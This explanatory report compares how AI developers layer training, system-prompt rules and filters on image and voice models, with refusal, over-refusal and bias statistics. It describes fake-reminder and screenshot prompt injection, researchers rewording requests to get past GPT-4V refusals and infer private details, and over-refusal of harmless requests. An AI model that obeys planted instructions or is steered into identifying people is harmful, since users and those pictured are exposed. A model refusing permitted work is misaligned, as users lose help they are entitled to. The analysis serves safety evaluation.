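Anthropic adds at least one type of reminder, the one for long conversations, to the end of the user's message, where a user could type a fake one. In the same prompt, Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, and that it should be wary of any text at the end of a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic and encourages it to drop its values.

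### Image tests in the 2024 addenda

Anthropic intended the 378-prompt exercise as a baseline for later models. It published two addenda to the card in 2024, but neither includes a score to compare with that baseline.

In the June addendum, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's vision tests measured only ability. The model answered 94.7% of questions about science diagrams correctly, up from 88.1% for Claude 3 Opus, and 90.8% of questions about charts, up from 80.8%. A model that reads diagrams better will probably misread fewer pictures in general, but these tests don't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was any better at noticing harmful ones.

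Anthropic measured refusals, but with text prompts. The last column of the table comes from the October addendum, which covers an upgraded version of the same model.

| Text test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat prompts refused | 92.0% | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless WildChat prompts refused | 11.9% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

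Between June and October, the refusal rate for harmless WildChat messages halved. The share of toxic messages that the model did not refuse tripled from 3.6% to 10.8%, though a model can answer a toxic message without saying anything harmful. Anthropic published no such figures for prompts with images, so the addenda don't show whether the upgraded model also became more permissive with images.

For the October models, Anthropic reports that its own staff and outsiders did red-teaming with images, but it again gives no image results. It describes the overall findings in words. Testers covered fourteen policy areas in six languages and found that the upgraded Sonnet caused harm about as often as the June version, or slightly less often. The other new model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accepted only text at launch.

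The upgraded Sonnet could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click and what to type. This exposed it to prompt injection through any text on the screen. Anthropic built test sets of such attacks and trained both October models on adversarial conversations. It also advised developers using this feature to run it on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

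Anthropic didn't say how often the attacks still worked after training. OpenAI published such figures for ChatGPT agent the following July. Without comparable numbers for Claude, developers couldn't judge how much to rely on the training and how much on their own precautions.

Red-teamers identified other possible misuses of the computer-use feature, including creating accounts in bulk and getting past age checks. Anthropic considered none of them imminent and built new classifiers to watch for misuse. The model could still complete only 14.9% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 72% for people.

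According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2025) publishes a new card or addendum with each model family. The 2024 results therefore describe the Claude 3 generation and may not hold for later models.

### Four statements about naming people

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave no refusal rate in the Claude 3 card or its addenda for requests to identify people. It published statements about the behaviour instead, and their wording differs.

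| Place | What Anthropic wrote | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 card, March 2024 | Claude models "refuse to identify people in images" | Behaviour |
| Usage policy | Users may not use Claude for surveillance | Rule for users |
| Vision guide, 2024 | Claude "cannot be used to identify" people and "will refuse" | Rule and behaviour |
| App prompt, July 2024 | Claude responds as if it were "completely face blind" | Instruction |

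Anthropic mentions the refusal in the card's section on areas for improvement, in the same sentence where it says that Claude cannot search the web and knows nothing after August 2023. A reader could easily mistake the refusal for a third inability, although "refuse" implies a design choice.

The usage policy, as summarised in the card, also prohibits social scoring and law enforcement uses. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a 2026 post about a user's test of Claude, says the policy bans facial recognition in two places, apparently with police and other institutions in mind. The post criticises Anthropic for blurring the difference between what Claude cannot do and what it is not allowed to do.

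The vision guide supports that criticism. Anthropic lists the refusal to name people under limitations, next to Claude's difficulty reading clock faces and counting objects. Unlike the refusal, those are inabilities, which better training could remove. Anthropic kept the same wording about people in a later edition that has example code for Claude 3.5.

The guide is also evidence that the refusal comes from training. Anthropic wrote it mainly for developers who send images through the API, where the app's system prompt does not apply, and told them that Claude would refuse there too. A hidden filter or instruction on the API could have the same effect, but Anthropic mentions neither in the guide.

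The published prompts also indicate that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku probably learned in training to refuse to name people. On 12 July 2024, Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the face-blindness rule, but its prompts for the two older models didn't mention faces. According to the card, those models refused as well. However, by September Anthropic was publishing separate Sonnet prompts for conversations with and without images, so it may have had an image prompt for the older models that it never published.

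None of the four statements says that Claude is unable to recognise faces, though its replies may give that impression. When minimaxir showed Claude Sonnet 4 a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, it replied that it could not identify them.

### What the face-blindness rule required

In its 2024 prompts, Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if" it were face blind, an instruction that would be unnecessary for a model that could not recognise anyone. Anthropic also told Claude not to mention anything about a person that it could know only by recognising them. For example, if shown a photograph of a famous tennis player at dinner, Claude should not bring up Wimbledon.

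Claude could ask the user who the person was. If the user gave a name, Claude could discuss that person but was not supposed to confirm that the name matched the face. This rule prevented users from testing a list of guesses until Claude agreed with one.

The rule lets Claude describe people without naming them, as blind testers of Be My Eyes had wanted. But it has no exception for historical figures. It also doesn't specify what Claude should do if a caption or name badge identifies the person, though OpenAI's rule for voices did cover the equivalent case.

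Anthropic later made the rule more forceful. The image prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku begins the rule with "CRITICAL" and describes Claude as face blind even to celebrities, business people and politicians. Anthropic dates this prompt October 2024, but it mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose model name includes a February 2025 date, so Anthropic must have written or revised the prompt after that. Willison (2024) suspected that some lines in Claude's prompts exist to correct annoying behaviour in the underlying model. The stronger wording may be one such correction, since Anthropic would have had little reason to insist on the rule if Claude had reliably refused to name celebrities.

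In the same image prompts, Anthropic told Claude to repeat and summarise any instructions in a picture before proceeding. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but this would alert a user to instructions hidden in an image. Planted instructions were a greater danger in the computer use feature, but in October 2024 this line could not protect it, because the line was in the app's prompt and Anthropic offered the feature only through the API.

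Woolf's 2025 test also suggested that the refusals come from training, since Claude refused even though the app's published prompt contained no privacy rule. But a rule's absence from the published prompt is weak evidence that Claude never receives it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from extra blocks of instructions, which Anthropic adds depending on the features in use. A rule about faces could be in such a block.

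### Claude's voice

In August 2025, Anthropic described Claude's outputs as text-based, including "text-to-speech voice output". Claude therefore writes its answer as text and a separate program reads it aloud, as in older voice systems that chained separate programs together.

Claude itself therefore cannot slip into a user's voice as GPT-4o could, and any copying would have to come from the text-to-speech program.

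It is less clear how Claude receives the user's speech, because Anthropic mentions only "multimodal input capabilities". If Claude receives audio and not just a transcript, it would need rules on identifying speakers like the ones OpenAI wrote for GPT-4o.

The Claude 3 card and its 2024 addenda cover text, images and screenshots but include no tests of speech. The risks of persuasion and attachment that OpenAI described for GPT-4o would remain even if a separate text-to-speech program produced the voice.

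### Pictures drawn in code

Claude has no image generator, but it can write code that draws a picture, for example in SVG, a text format that describes shapes. In the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Willison found a new rule against using such code to draw known characters, logos and specific artworks. Claude has to consider what the finished picture would show, so a user can't get around the rule by describing a character without naming it.

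In Anthropic's example in the prompt, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered him the axolotl in almost the same words. His test shows that Claude can follow the example, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a character that the prompt doesn't describe. The rule applies only in Anthropic's apps, so if a developer asks for the hedgehog through the API, the response depends on what Claude learned in training.

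## Image generation in GPT-4o and Gemini: how the safeguards are layered

GPT-4o and some Gemini models generate images directly, whereas Claude can draw only by writing code. ChatGPT at first used a separate component, DALL·E 3, which turns a text prompt into a new image, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Because DALL·E 3 received only text, a text filter could check its entire input.

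On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 with an image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and the new generator as autoregressive. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over many steps, while an autoregressive model builds it piece by piece, as GPT-4o does with speech. The new generator can draw on all of what GPT-4o learned in training. It also accepts pictures as well as text, so a filter that checks only text misses any part of the request that is in a picture.

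In ChatGPT, the chat model starts image generation by calling a tool, as it did with DALL·E 3. This separation lets OpenAI check the request after the call and the picture before the user sees it.

### The risks OpenAI named

OpenAI listed three abilities that created new risks:

- **Changing uploaded images.** A user can supply one or more pictures and get an altered version, including of a real person who never agreed to it.
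- **Photorealism.** Some results look like photographs, so viewers may take them for evidence.
- **Following detailed instructions.** The model can write legible text and draw diagrams, which could include plans for a weapon.

OpenAI added no tests to those it had done for GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks such as biological weapons. The company took a different view of diagrams a year later.

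### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of him badly beaten. The request meets three safeguards in this order:

| Safeguard | When it acts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model refusal | Before the chat model calls the image tool | Safety training |
| Prompt blocking | After the call, before the tool draws anything | Filter on text and uploaded pictures |
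| Output blocking | After the tool has drawn the picture | Filter on the finished picture |

GPT-4o's chat model can decline to call the image generation tool because of its post-training. If it calls the tool, text and image classifiers check the request. If they allow it, the tool generates the image, and OpenAI checks the result with classifiers for child sexual abuse material and with a "reasoning monitor", a model it trained to reason about the company's content rules. The monitor counts as a filter, however capable it is, because training it did not change the generator's weights.

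OpenAI applies stricter versions of all three to users it believes are under 18, so the extra protection depends on OpenAI guessing their age correctly.

The only trained refusal in this list concerns whether to start generating an image. OpenAI doesn't describe any safety training that would make the generator itself produce harmless images after the tool call. It had similarly combined training with a filter for GPT-4o's preset voices, but that training shaped the sound the model produced.

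### What the chat model's refusals added and cost

OpenAI tested the system with thousands of conversations from outside red-teamers, thousands more that it generated automatically, and a set of text prompts based on real use. It ran each set twice, once with only the two filters and once with the chat model's refusals added. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates. In each cell, the rate before the arrow is for the filters alone, and the rate after it includes the refusals.

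| Test | Prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers, all subjects | Thousands | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated, all subjects | Thousands | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Not given | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
| Erotic content, red-teamers | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic content, automated | 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
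| Violence, abuse and hate, red-teamers | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violence, abuse and hate, automated | 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Illicit instructions, red-teamers | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Illicit instructions, automated | 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

The chat model's trained refusals made the system safer on both sets of prompts, but also led it to refuse considerably more harmless requests. On the red-teamers' prompts, unsafe output fell by 1.6 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 8.5 points. On the automated prompts, unsafe output fell by 0.6 points and over-refusal rose by 6.9 points.

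Violence, abuse and hate account for much of this. In this category, the refusals nearly halved unsafe output on the red-teamers' prompts but raised the share of acceptable requests the system declined to a fifth. OpenAI had deliberately set loose rules here. It generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in educational or critical pictures that don't clearly praise extremism. A chat model that refuses requests because of their subject alone would block many pictures that the rules allow.

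These figures understate how many bad requests the chat model refused, because they count only the ones that the filters would have missed. They also don't show how much prompt blocking and output blocking achieved, together or separately, because OpenAI published no run without the filters and none with just one of them.

The results for real-world prompts are harder to interpret. The system almost never refused acceptable requests, as expected with ordinary prompts, but about 7% of the results broke the rules, more than in either adversarial set. OpenAI says it drew examples from different safety categories, so this is probably not the rate across all requests. OpenAI doesn't explain why the system did worse on these prompts. All of them were text, so they don't test edits to uploaded photographs.

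The red-teamers' result for illicit instructions is close to worthless. With 25 prompts, each prompt counts for 4 percentage points of a simple share, so an unsafe rate of 0.1% must come from rounding or some kind of averaging.

### Children

OpenAI uses filters to enforce its rules on pictures of children. It scans all uploads for known abuse images with Safer, a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. When OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. A Thorn classifier looks for new abuse material in both uploads and generated pictures, and another classifier blocks sexual content involving minors. OpenAI has since published a model card for its own abuse-image classifier.

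At launch, users could ask for a realistic picture of an imaginary child but could not edit a photograph of a real one. To enforce this, OpenAI adapted a classifier from its video generator Sora. The classifier sorts each upload into one of three groups, and labels a picture that has both an adult and a child as "child". OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images:

| Label | Images | Precision | Recall |
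|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Realistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Realistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A recall of 0.97 means that the classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 children, and users could have edited those photographs unless another safeguard blocked them. The classifier also failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It overlooked only about 20 realistic people, so it must have labelled most of those 206 as children. Users would have been unable to edit roughly one in five photographs of adults. OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. The rate could be lower in ordinary use if the test included an unusually high share of young-looking adults, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

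### Public figures and other real adults

GPT-4o can often draw a public figure from the name alone. OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures in DALL·E, but in March 2025 it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, citing their uses in education, history, satire and political speech. It applied the same limits to these pictures as to edits of photographs of ordinary people, including limits on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and illicit instructions. It also tries to block realistic pictures of public figures who are minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* likewise reported that the new system was meant to have fewer content restrictions than the old one.

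OpenAI doesn't say which layer enforces its rules on public figures. It could have enforced the old ban with a list of names, but the new rule requires judging what the person is doing in the picture. The reasoning monitor suits that task because it examines the finished image. Public figures can also opt out. Retraining the generator for each opt-out would be impractical, so OpenAI probably uses a filter or an instruction.

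There are some kinds of abuse that none of the layers can detect. A picture of a pupil beside a particular brand of dog food might look harmless to an outsider but hurt the pupil, if classmates use that brand to taunt them. OpenAI acknowledges that users may bully people in ways only the target would understand, and asks people to report such cases.

OpenAI also added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, which GPT-4o could do to some extent when given the artist's name. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the chat model to refuse or used a filter.

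### Bias, which a filter cannot catch

A filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect that nearly every doctor a model generates is a man, because no single picture of a male doctor is a problem. OpenAI therefore planned to reduce this kind of bias through more post-training with more diverse examples.

It compared the new generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts that left a person's traits open, such as "a happy person" or a group of construction workers:

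| Trait and prompt | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, one person | Male 86%, female 14% | Male 79%, female 21% |
| Gender, groups | Male 61%, female 35% | Male 56%, female 44% |
| Race, one person | White 90%, East Asian 7%, Middle Eastern 2%, Latino 1% | White 67%, Black 19%, Latino 5%, Middle Eastern 5%, East Asian 2%, Indian 2% |
| Race, groups | White 81%, East Asian 13%, Black 3%, Latino 2%, Middle Eastern 1% | White 64%, Black 21%, Latino 6%, East Asian 4%, Indian 3%, Middle Eastern 1% |
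| Skin tone, one person | Light 90%, medium 10% | Light 59%, medium 29%, dark 12% |
| Skin tone, groups | Light 88%, medium 9%, dark 3% | Light 62%, medium 24%, dark 15% |

OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often the results varied at all. Its other measure, Shannon entropy, is 0 if everyone belongs to one class and 1 if all classes are equally common.

| Trait and prompt | Prompts with varied results, DALL·E 3 → GPT-4o | Entropy, DALL·E 3 → GPT-4o |
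|---|---|---|
| Gender, one person | 35% → 46% | 0.17 → 0.27 |
| Gender, groups | 95% → 100% | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| Race, one person | 52% → 85% | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| Race, groups | 80% → 100% | 0.27 → 0.50 |
| Skin tone, one person | 61% → 96% | 0.18 → 0.50 |
| Skin tone, groups | 89% → 100% | 0.26 → 0.61 |

GPT-4o did better on every summary measure, but the share of East Asian people in its pictures fell by more than two thirds, and neither generator produced a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or people with very dark skin. Gender diversity improved least. For more than half of the single-person prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender.

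A model can also add demographic variety where it doesn't belong. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024 after it depicted historical figures with the wrong race. OpenAI tested for this with prompts such as "the founding fathers", and GPT-4o gave people the expected traits 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

### Images 2.0: each filter measured separately

OpenAI added the generator to its API in April 2025 as gpt-image-1 and released version 1.5 that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated 21 April, gives separate results for the prompt filter and the image filter, which the addendum did not.

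OpenAI also changed the first safeguard. In 2025, it relied on the chat model's own training to refuse harmful requests. According to the 2026 card, safety classifiers now make these early refusals, checking each request before it reaches the image model. OpenAI trained "thinking mode", in which the model reasons and searches the web before it draws, to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. This extends the safe completions it introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI mentions no such training for the ordinary "instant" mode.

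OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and had a model judge each result ten times. In instant mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The prompt filter would have caught 529 of these, the picture filter 598, and the two together 658. In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, and the filters would have caught 222, 357 and 406. From these counts one can work out how many forbidden pictures would have reached the user under each arrangement, as a share of all the pictures:

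| Filters switched on | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Picture filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Without filters, thinking mode produced 70% fewer forbidden pictures than instant mode, which OpenAI attributes to the training. With both filters on, the two modes showed forbidden pictures at nearly the same rate. The filters caught 96.1% of the forbidden pictures in instant mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. The training had probably removed the blatant cases, which are also easiest to filter, and left the subtle ones. If the filters had kept their higher rate, only about 0.3% of thinking mode's pictures would have been forbidden ones that got past them. The benefits of training and filtering overlap, so a developer can't add them up.

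The prompt and picture filters overlap less with each other. In instant mode, the picture filter missed 87 forbidden pictures. The prompt filter caught 60 of these (69%), not far below its overall rate of 77%, so a second filter that checks different material is evidently worth having.

The 2026 card gives no over-refusal figures, although the addendum had given them for the trained layer. OpenAI tested the filters only on pictures that broke the rules, so the card shows how well each filter blocks those pictures but not how many harmless ones it would also block.

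OpenAI had also changed its view of diagrams. It asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert found a few accurate enough that they might help. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy for images, which its safety model applies to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI tested this filter on 772 images and reports that it performs about as well as the equivalent filter for text, but doesn't give the scores.

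### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI added a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. A holiday photograph and the words "remove the swimsuit" may each pass a separate filter, but together they are a request for a sexual deepfake.

The new test sorts hostile prompts by outcome. The user gets a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture.

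| Subject | Safe picture, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe, Sunburst | Unsafe, Flare | Unsafe, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
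| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, including religious figures and faked scenes of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The system relies on blocking much more for some kinds of prompts than for others. Sunburst answered most hateful prompts with an acceptable picture, but the system blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts. Without the filters, sexual content would probably be the biggest problem. However, OpenAI counts a blocked prompt as a prevented unsafe picture, and some of those prompts might have produced nothing objectionable.

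The rate of unsafe pictures fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures is statistically significant. Some categories were evidently small. The extremism percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, which would make the 2.56% for Images 2.0 a single picture. OpenAI doesn't separate the prompt filter from the picture filter in this card, and again gives no over-refusal rate.

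To test for severe risks, OpenAI gave the models existing biology and cybersecurity questions, had them write their reasoning and answer in a generated image, and graded the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological filter as a precaution.

Images 2.6 followed on 4 November and also has a system card. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), it can turn an existing image into a short animation, and people make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that volume, if one image in 100,000 were unsafe, there would be 40,000 unsafe images a week.

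### Filters that customers can adjust

Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Releases its Advanced Image Generation Model to the ChatGPT API* reports that developers who use OpenAI's gpt-image-1 through the API can change how strictly it moderates content. They can adjust this filter but can't change what the model learned in training.

A looser setting doesn't always prevent blocks, at least in one developer's experience. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, the developer reported that requests to gpt-image-2 on its low setting were blocked even though they always worked in ChatGPT. The developer couldn't tell whether the filter was stricter or the model was producing worse pictures, because the error mentioned only "the safety system".

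Google Cloud gives developers more to go on. Its documentation for image generation distinguishes three cases:

| What happened | What the developer's program receives |
|---|---|
| The model refused | Usually a written explanation, with the status STOP |
| A filter blocked the prompt | A "blocked reason" in the feedback on the prompt |
| A filter blocked the picture | A status such as IMAGE_SAFETY |

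Google also uses numerical codes to identify what kind of content triggered a block. It can block realistic depictions of celebrities and children at either the prompt or the image stage. One code covers faces in finished images when the request's settings don't allow people, and another covers personal information in prompts, such as home addresses. Access terms supplement these filters, since whether a customer may generate images of children depends on the request's settings or on an allowlist.

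With these signals, an outsider could send a set of prompts and count how many the model refused and how many the filters stopped. The count would still be incomplete, because when a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, the outsider can't tell whether the model would have refused it.

### Google's cards for image and video models

Google's cards are much less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) includes sixteen comparisons of image quality with rival generators, including one on editing characters, but no safety scores. Google lists the same data filtering, training and product filters as for Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying model, and refers readers to that model's card for more detail on safety. But Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, so its safety scores don't measure how often the image model produces forbidden images. Google says specialist red-teamers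 and evaluators outside the development team tested the image model, but doesn't report what they found. The card's six safety policies don't mention public figures or edits to photographs of real people, although Google Cloud has filter codes for celebrities and faces.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers a model that makes and edits video with sound. Google sorts its safeguards into pre-training and post-training mitigations, but the "post-training" list includes production filters and the SynthID watermark, neither of which trains the model. Taken literally, the heading would wrongly suggest that these protections are in the model's weights rather than in programs around it. The pre-training measure was more varied captions, intended to help the model represent a wide range of concepts accurately.

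OpenAI also adopted SynthID for Images 2.5, using it alongside C2PA metadata. This metadata is a standard record of a file's origin, and OpenAI had attached it to GPT-4o's images since 2025.

Omni Flash can also change what a person says in an existing video. Google has restricted this feature while it works out how to offer it safely. The model itself can still do this, so the protection lasts only as long as Google keeps the restriction.

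## What outside tests of released models found

Outsiders can check some of the developers' claims by sending the same pictures or recordings to several released models, marking the answers and counting the refusals. But they usually can't see which layer of the system produced a refusal.

Refusals also distort measurements of ability. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*, its overall accuracy is

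(1 − r) × a

A model that refuses 40% of questions and answers 90% of the others correctly scores 54%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 46% wrong. The first model could reveal far more if its refusals failed.

Counting refusals takes judgement because models refuse in different ways. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested ten models as assistants with a first-person view, notes that the open model Qwen2.5-Omni often refuses with a stock phrase and stops, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 tends to warn the user and suggest something safer. The researchers counted both as refusals if the answer gave no usable harmful help. A program that only searches for the word "sorry" would miss many of Muse Spark's refusals.

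### Photographs with nobody in them

OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) studied what GPT-4V and six other models could infer about people from photographs that mostly did not show them. They collected photographs that people had posted on Reddit under pseudonyms. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a football team's logo on a dormitory room wall and inferred that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

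The researchers labelled the pictures by hand, using web searches when needed, and dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels in eight categories, including age, income and place of residence. Only 9.7% of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person.

When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions and answered 20.6% correctly. After they reworded the requests to avoid refusals, it answered 77.6% correctly, and 76.4% on images where nobody was visible. It was best at inferring sex (94.5%) and worst at income (46.3%). It scored 87.0% on place of residence, counting answers that got only the country right, and its answers were as precise as the label in 58.4% of cases.

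The photographs were the same in both rounds, so a filter that examined only the pictures cannot explain why the refusals disappeared. The original refusals must have depended on the words of the request, through safety training, an instruction or a text filter. When GPT-4V did not refuse the plain questions, it got only about 45% of them right (20.6 out of 45.5), so some of its replies were probably non-committal without counting as refusals.

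The 77.6% measures accuracy only on details that a person had managed to work out from the picture, so it doesn't mean that a typical snapshot reveals three quarters of its owner's details. The speed and low cost are more worrying, because labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. Better refusals from OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem, since CogAgent-VQA, which anyone can download, got 66.4% right.

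### Linking several clues to one person

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested more than 50 models on a harder task: connecting scattered pieces of information about one person. They invented 40 people and gave each one ten images and a written description, linked by details such as a face, a name or an address. Some questions asked the model to decide whether two images belonged to the same person, while others required several steps, such as going from a face to a place and then to an identity. They asked the questions in English and Chinese and counted a refusal as a failure, so a high score means a greater risk to privacy.

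| Model | Linking score | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 4% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 39% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 45% | 0.91 |

GPT-5's overall score was about half that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but when GPT-5 answered, it was right slightly more often. OpenAI's models had the ability to answer but refused in many cases. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81, so it refused at most about a fifth of the questions.

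GPT-5 refused more questions when the researchers let it reason more, from 30% at low effort to 50% at medium and 68% at high. (The 45% in the table is also for medium effort, as the paper gives slightly different rates in different places.) Sun and colleagues conclude that more reasoning made GPT-5 more aware of privacy. An input filter can't explain the increase because it receives the same request at every setting, but the model's own reasoning or a check on its output could.

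Refusals explain only part of the drop in GPT-5's score at high effort. The score fell to 0.10, but the model still answered about a third of the questions, so it got only about a third of those answers right. Some replies may have been evasive or cut short without counting as refusals.

Refusal rates also varied by language. At medium effort, GPT-5 refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, refused 28% in Chinese and 8% in English. A refusal rate measured only in English may therefore be wrong for users of other languages.

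The people in MultiPriv are invented, so no model could have learned their faces in training, and everything a model needed was in the material it received. A rule against naming faces from memory gives little protection in this situation, or to the student whose dormitory wall shows where she comes from. It does protect someone a stranger has photographed against a blank wall. How much the rule protects a person depends on what else is in the picture and what material the person asking already has.

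### A name in the reasoning but not in the answer

The user whose 2026 post criticised Anthropic's wording about faces had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on pictures of six public figures. The app showed an account of Claude's reasoning along with each answer. In three cases Claude named the person in the reasoning but declined to in the answer. In one case it gave the name in the answer, and in the other two it named nobody in either place.

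The tester thinks Claude relied on context. The four people it named appeared with clues such as tattoos, distinctive clothes or a recognisable event, while the other two pictures offered almost none. But Claude may have recognised some of the faces and cited the clues as an acceptable reason for naming them. The tester concedes that tattoos and build are close to what a ban on facial recognition is meant to cover. Fame could also have mattered, since Claude has probably seen more pictures of a film star than of an author.

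The tester calls this a pilot study at best. It had no control group, all six people were public figures, and Opus 4.6 was the only model tested. A commenter noted that the app displays a summary of the reasoning, so the wording may not be Claude's original. If the summaries are roughly accurate, the safeguard affected what Claude wrote in its answer more than what it worked out beforehand. Either training or an instruction could produce that result.

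If a user can read the name just above the refusal, they learn almost everything that Anthropic's rule against naming people was meant to withhold.

### Refusing to recognise a friend

Some users have a good reason to want a person recognised. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 models could recognise someone or something the user had introduced. For example, a user might show the model two photographs of a friend, upload a third and ask whether the friend is in it. The researchers prepared about 10,000 questions on 111 people, animals, objects and fictional characters. They replaced every name with a placeholder, so no model had to know who anyone was.

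OpenAI's and Anthropic's models often declined to answer questions about people. In the worst case, a model gave evasive replies to 2,237 of 7,501 such questions, or 30%. Google's Gemini models were the only commercial models tested that did not do this.

Weak vision is unlikely to be the cause, because at the start of a conversation the commercial models did better than the open ones on animals (73.4% against 69.2%) and objects (79.1% against 75.7%). But they did worse at recognising people (68.9% against 74.3%), and much worse on questions that combined a picture with a person's likes and dislikes (37.0% against 52.8%).

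The table gives overall accuracy for all four kinds of subject, depending on how the user introduced them:

| Model | Introduced in words | Introduced with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 15.8% |

Every question had either two or four possible answers, so guessing would have earned at least 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below that because it often described the picture instead of picking an answer, for example by saying that two men were sitting side by side. Kim and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which missed these descriptions, so their totals understate how often Claude avoided the question.

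This caution disadvantages blind users who had hoped that Be My AI would one day tell them who was in the room. But someone could introduce an ex-partner to the model in the same way and then search other people's photographs for her. The model cannot check whether the person in the pictures agreed.

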